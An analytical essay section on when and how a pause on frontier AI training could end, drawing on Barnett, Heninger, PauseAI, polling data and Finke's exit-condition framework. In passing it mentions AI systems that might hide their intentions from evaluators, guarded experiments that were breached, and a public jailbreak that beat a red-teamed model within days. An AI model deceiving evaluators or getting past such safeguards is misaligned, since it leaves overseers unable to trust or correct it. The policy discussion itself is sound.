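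Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take future generations into account by asking whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely ever to happen. They argue that acceleration may raise the risk in the short run but typically lowers the total risk, because civilisation spends less time at each level of technology and because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. With good policy, the risk first rises and then falls as technology advances, so faster growth brings the safer period forward. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

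In Gan's terms, their first reason applies to state hazard, because faster progress means less time at each level. Faster progress doesn't reduce the step hazard of moving from one level to the next. The 2024 argument is also about "sector-neutral" acceleration, which doesn't favour one kind of technology over another. A pause on AI capabilities that lets safety research continue is not neutral, so the argument counts more against halting technology in general than against this kind of pause. It would be stronger against a pause that also held up safety research, because people would spend longer with the existing dangers and learn little about reducing the next ones.

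Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if faster development adds enough danger of its own. Supporters of a pause usually argue that a race to superintelligence would meet both conditions.

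## Why a pause might never end, or end too soon, and how exits can be designed

A pause can continue because nobody is able or willing to lift it, or collapse before it has achieved much, although Gan and Bostrom treat its length as something a government can choose. Which outcome is more likely depends on who gains from the pause and on how its rules say it should end.

### The case that a pause would not end

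In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary AI pause could easily become indefinite. He had no firm view on whether a brief pause would be good, but he worried that society might restrict advanced AI with no predictable end date and hold it back for more than ten years. He put the chance of this at between 10% and 50%.

Barnett described three ways a pause might never end. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have done with human cloning. They could keep extending a pause they had meant to be short. Or regulators could leave AI development legal but make the requirements so strict that nobody could meet them.

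His example of a short pause that grew was Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. It led to a plan to close every German nuclear plant. This isn't a clear case of drift, though, because the German parliament voted for the closures that summer. The moratorium may have made that vote easier to win.

Barnett thought a pause would do more harm the longer it lasted. People would miss out on medicines and wealth, and as training became cheaper, governments would have to police ever smaller computers. He concluded that an indefinite pause would probably fail without "a worldwide police state" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*). In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose similarly doubted that a global pause could ever achieve its supporters' goals, and thought the institutions needed to enforce one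 would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

Bloomberg's editors saw little harm in a brief pause but expected it to evolve into "a more generalized opposition to progress", according to the blog post *On Pausing AI* (2023). They pointed out that nobody can ever be fully confident that a technology will have only good effects. A pause that waits for such confidence would therefore never end.

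### Six ways a pause could get stuck

**Gathering the evidence to end a pause requires studying the banned systems.** Researchers can learn only so much about a powerful model by studying weaker ones. Barnett doubted that developers could prove a new system safe even after decades, because the system might hide its intentions. After the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, biologists got around the same difficulty by carrying out one of the feared experiments under maximum containment. A pause on AI can do the same if its rules allow a few closely guarded experiments, but guarding them is the difficult part, as the breaches of 2026 showed.

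**The exit condition can change.** People who oppose a technology for several reasons can raise a new objection each time one is answered. The EU's halt on genetically modified crops fits this pattern well, because much of the restriction on growing them remained after governments got the labelling rules they had asked for.

**Enforcers and protected firms gain from continuing a pause.** A regulator takes the blame for an accident but rarely for a product that never appeared. In 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts blames regulators who kept tightening the rules until new plants were uneconomic. Slower growth in electricity demand and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident also hurt the industry, so regulators were probably only part of the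 cause. The nuclear case is weak evidence about firms that benefit from a restriction. Japan's temporary textile laws, which lasted 20 years, are a closer match.

**Overhang makes lifting the pause more dangerous.** If chips keep improving during a pause, the jump in AI capability when it ends grows each year, and governments may become more reluctant to allow it. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 counts against this, since a stock of untested designs seems to have made the Soviet Union more willing to resume testing. An overhang makes those who would fall behind afraid to end a pause, but it gives whoever is best prepared a reason to end it.

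**A pause might never end if no country wants to restart first.** Each country may prefer to wait if it expects the others to follow its restart. The current moratorium on nuclear tests fits this pattern fairly well, since Russia has said it would test only if the United States did. But nuclear powers can maintain their existing weapons without tests, so they give up little by waiting. A country might gain enough from AI training to restart even if it expected others to follow.

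**Continuation is the default.** The US national emergency over Iran has lasted since 1979 because presidents renew it every year. A pause that needed no renewal would presumably be even harder to end. Of the mechanisms that can prolong a pause, this one has the most evidence and is the easiest to remove, because drafters can choose a different default.

Past cases give reasonable support to moving conditions, one-sided incentives for regulators and continuation by default as reasons a pause might persist. None of these is specific to AI. The shortage of evidence and the overhang depend most on the technology, and they have weaker support as causes of persistence. Better rules could therefore remove some of the danger that a pause never ends before anyone solves the technical problems.

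### Replies to Barnett

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, accepts in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that AI could become taboo and that people would then lose its benefits, including help against other existential risks. To prevent this, it proposes stating clearly when development should resume.

However, PauseAI words that condition in two ways. It says in one place that development should resume once there is broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to build frontier AI safely, and in another that it should resume when "provably safe AI becomes possible". Ordinary evidence could produce a consensus, but a proof might never be found. Finke notes that many people in AI development consider provably safe systems intractable. A government that adopted the stricter wording could follow its own rule in good faith and never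 end the pause.

PauseAI has a better answer to the shortage of evidence: it would let an authority approve certain training runs. It would also limit the ban to large, general models, defined as those with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ training operations or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. The capability limit is out of date because many models on sale in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so the ban would cover much more than the small group of models PauseAI had in mind.

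Heninger's reply for AI Impacts starts with the nuclear industry. The United States built almost no new nuclear plants for 45 years after 1978. Regulation held back that one industry while the rest of society carried on, though someone told of this in 1978 might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger lists other technologies that ordinary institutions have stalled, including geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

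He also doubts that a ban in the leading countries would simply push AI research elsewhere, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and such clusters are hard to rebuild. Progress in algorithms should also slow as money and talented people move to other fields. This weakens Barnett's argument for a police state, which assumes that training keeps getting cheaper at roughly the present rate.

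Heninger mostly concedes that a pause could last. His examples cover about 50 years, and he reports that Barnett also thought existing institutions could hold AI back for that long. They disagree more about how bad such a pause would be. Heninger expects a future without advanced AI to be disappointing in places but still better than today. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* puts the chance of death or severe decline within a century at more than 50% if AI never arrives. But Alexander also thinks it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, and he thinks treaties usually fail because nobody signs them or they don't work.

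David Manheim was mostly persuaded by the debate that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that countries would indefinitely keep a policy they all agreed was irrelevant. The history of emergency powers is less reassuring, because a policy can survive without anyone checking whether it is still relevant.

Others would accept a very long pause if the danger remained. In *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”*, Rob Bensinger argued that a long pause is necessary because people are "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than themselves. If he is right, the reason for a pause could still hold after decades, and its length alone would not show that it had failed. It should be judged by whether the people in charge would notice and act if the danger fell.

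A long pause or quarantine might also harm the AI systems themselves, if they have interests. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) argued in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* that confining, monitoring or altering a being that can be harmed raises ethical questions, and that safety measures could do all three to AI systems. They saw a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare and recommended looking for measures that serve both. One reply is that the objection applies to isolating a running model but hardly at all to halting training, since an unbuilt model has no interests to harm. Doubt about an isolated model's welfare is a good reason to preserve its parameters and review the restriction regularly, but not to release it while it might hurt people.

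### Why a pause might collapse early

The opposite worry is that any pause would collapse before it could become permanent. Belrose's list of likely effects, reproduced in *Pause For Thought*, describes how this could happen. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily while their rivals paused. The researchers least concerned about safety would join laboratories in those countries, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories in participating countries would rent chips abroad. When to lift the pause would become a political fight largely unconnected to the state of safety research, and participating countries would disagree about it too.

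Competition has already helped end Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was voluntary and made by one company, so its end is better evidence about unilateral pauses than about treaties.

Secret work is harder to assess. PauseAI thinks that groups other than governments could not secretly gather enough computing power to train human-level AI until at least a decade after the big companies could do it. That estimate doesn't cover governments, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them. A secret AI programme could end a pause once discovered, because other members would then have a reason to restart.

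A pause imposed by a single government could also end in court. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a Brookings response to the 2023 open letter, predicted an immediate legal challenge to any American moratorium. Even a law passed by Congress might face a claim that the First Amendment protects the use of data to train a model, though Brookings calls this argument untested. AI companies would have strong reasons to sue, and far more money to do it with than the importers who defeated Trump's emergency tariffs in 2026.

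Brookings also expected that as a six-month moratorium neared its end, some people would want to extend it, others to lift it and others to replace it with new rules. Meanwhile, companies would be unable to plan their hiring and investment. They might spend more on lobbying than on preparing a safe restart, particularly if the rules included no requirements for one.

### Would public support last?

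Fading attention could also end a pause, but polls show little sign of it so far. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of American adults in October 2026 thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% said it was advancing too quickly in February, before the year's worst incidents. The comparison is rough because the polls offered different answer choices.

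*AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), by the campaign group Public Citizen, includes polls that go further back. In August 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down, and in March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed that development needed to slow. Different pollsters asked different questions, and Public Citizen favours regulation, but the figures suggest that support for a slowdown has lasted at least two and a half years.

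CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same week, 73% of respondents put safe and responsible development ahead of staying in the lead, while 23% chose the lead (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Many people apparently want both safety and the lead, and choose safety when a pollster makes them choose. A government defending a pause while China advanced could not count on them to make the same choice.

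The most direct question came from a six-country poll for Politico, reported in Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, which asked people to choose between pausing further development to reduce risks and continuing it for significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while between 30% and 40% in each country wanted to continue. Pausing had a clear lead, but only about half the public supported it, even before anyone had to give up those benefits.

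How much a pause would affect people depends on what it covers. In an October poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, yet 50% called it good for them personally (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). A halt on new training that left existing products on sale would take little away from those who say they benefit. Emergency measures have tended to last when they didn't burden ordinary people daily, so voters might tolerate such a pause for years without thinking much about it.

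Politicians are a less reliable source of support. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and President Trump has opposed slowing down despite the polls. A pause that depended on one party could end with the next election. However, people under 30 are more worried than those over 60, so support need not fade as generations change if young people keep their views.

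Experts seem to agree more about starting a pause than about ending one. Nearly all respondents in the survey cited by Alaga and Schuett wanted labs to pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Finke proposes asking experts in the United States and China what the main risks are and how best to address them, and expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority. A pause could therefore begin with broad expert support but reach its end date without an agreed test for lifting it.

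### Finke's method for choosing an exit

Finke offers the most systematic treatment of this problem. He assumes an agreement between NATO's members and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. Governments would relax it by raising the cap in steps, and he asks what should allow each increase. He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy is whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it.
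- Verifiability is whether all the parties can tell that someone has met it.
- Preservation of sovereignty is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if its own assessment changes.
- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He bases this order on the assumption that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably care more about sovereignty and less about accuracy. He then grades seven kinds of condition.

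| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
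| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and not all of them are settled. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table. His high grade for verifying an absence of incidents also looks generous, because developers noticed some of the 2026 incidents only weeks later, and he warns that it can be unclear whether to attribute harm to an AI system, its user or its maker. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could also cause incidents on purpose.

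Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. Finke defines preparedness as both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment. He considers several ways to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the agreement, but governments might not accept how it weighs the risks. Developers could instead be required to explain a model's outputs in terms of a complete set of understandable internal features, but nobody has yet turned this requirement into a precise test.

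A third possibility is to pay people to try to make a model produce harmful output, and relax the limit if they fail. Finke describes a system that was tested this way for about 3,000 hours without any tester succeeding on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have relaxed its limit on the basis of a finding that public testing soon overturned.

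### His recommendation under pressure

Finke recommends deferring the condition because nobody can yet write a good one. The cap would take effect immediately and last five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

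This design prevents the cap from continuing by default, since keeping it beyond five years would require a new agreement. It also eases the shortage of evidence, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the cap, giving researchers new systems to study, and each increase in the cap would allow slightly stronger ones. But the same improvements in data and algorithms would make the cap less effective.

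The plan protects less well against a moving exit condition. Governments that wanted to keep the cap could insist on conditions that no developer could meet. Once these were in force, the organisation would judge whether anyone had met them, and it would have the incentive to refuse that regulators usually have. Finke gives the parties the final say on the conditions partly to prevent overly strict ones, but that protection works only while they are negotiating.

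The more serious weakness is that the pause could end too early. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the cap to expire, all without breaking the agreement or withdrawing from it. New START expired in much this way in 2026. The end would also be abrupt, because the careful steps apply only if the parties have agreed on conditions. If talks failed, developers could use five years of accumulated chips at once, which the steps were supposed to prevent. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, which is a further reason for doubt.

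Finke bases the four-month notice period on how long data centres take to build. He imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could resume after a four-month notice period and still stay ahead. But a member could also use the clause to start a race. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is an odd precedent because Japan's notice ended it for every member.

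### Three kinds of exit and what each invites

An automatic lapse offers the best protection against a pause lasting too long, but the worst against it ending too soon. Finke points out that developers who expect a pause to lapse can spend its last years preparing, and that the renewal date gives lobbyists an obvious target. An automatic lapse is tolerable for a short halt with a limited task, such as repairing a sandbox, but much riskier for a treaty on which several countries have based their security.

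Relaxing the limit in steps gives researchers evidence from each stage before the next and releases an overhang gradually. It typically fails when a series of small increases ends the pause too early. Each increase in a training cap could look harmless beside the one before, as with the stages of GPT-2's release, so the systems it allows need to be compared with those that existed when the pause began. Steps also have to be reversible where possible, so nobody should publish the parameters of a model trained under a newly raised limit until the next review.

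A body appointed to set the conditions for ending a pause can use what it learns along the way, unlike a fixed end date. But the pause may last too long if the body's members fear blame for an accident, or end too soon if the companies they regulate gain influence over them. Giving the body a deadline and making it publish its reasons would help keep the pause from dragging on. Independent funding and a ban on members moving straight to an AI company would help limit company influence, though regulators in other industries have found such rules hard to keep strict.

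Drafters could combine the three so that a missed deadline neither froze the cap nor abolished it. If the body had not decided by the review date, the cap could rise by one small, preset step unless most of the parties voted to hold it for another year. Supporters of a permanent ban would then have to keep winning votes, while anyone who blocked the talks in order to race ahead would gain only one step. The cap would still rise without proof of safety, so the size of the step would have to reflect how much unexamined risk the parties could accept.
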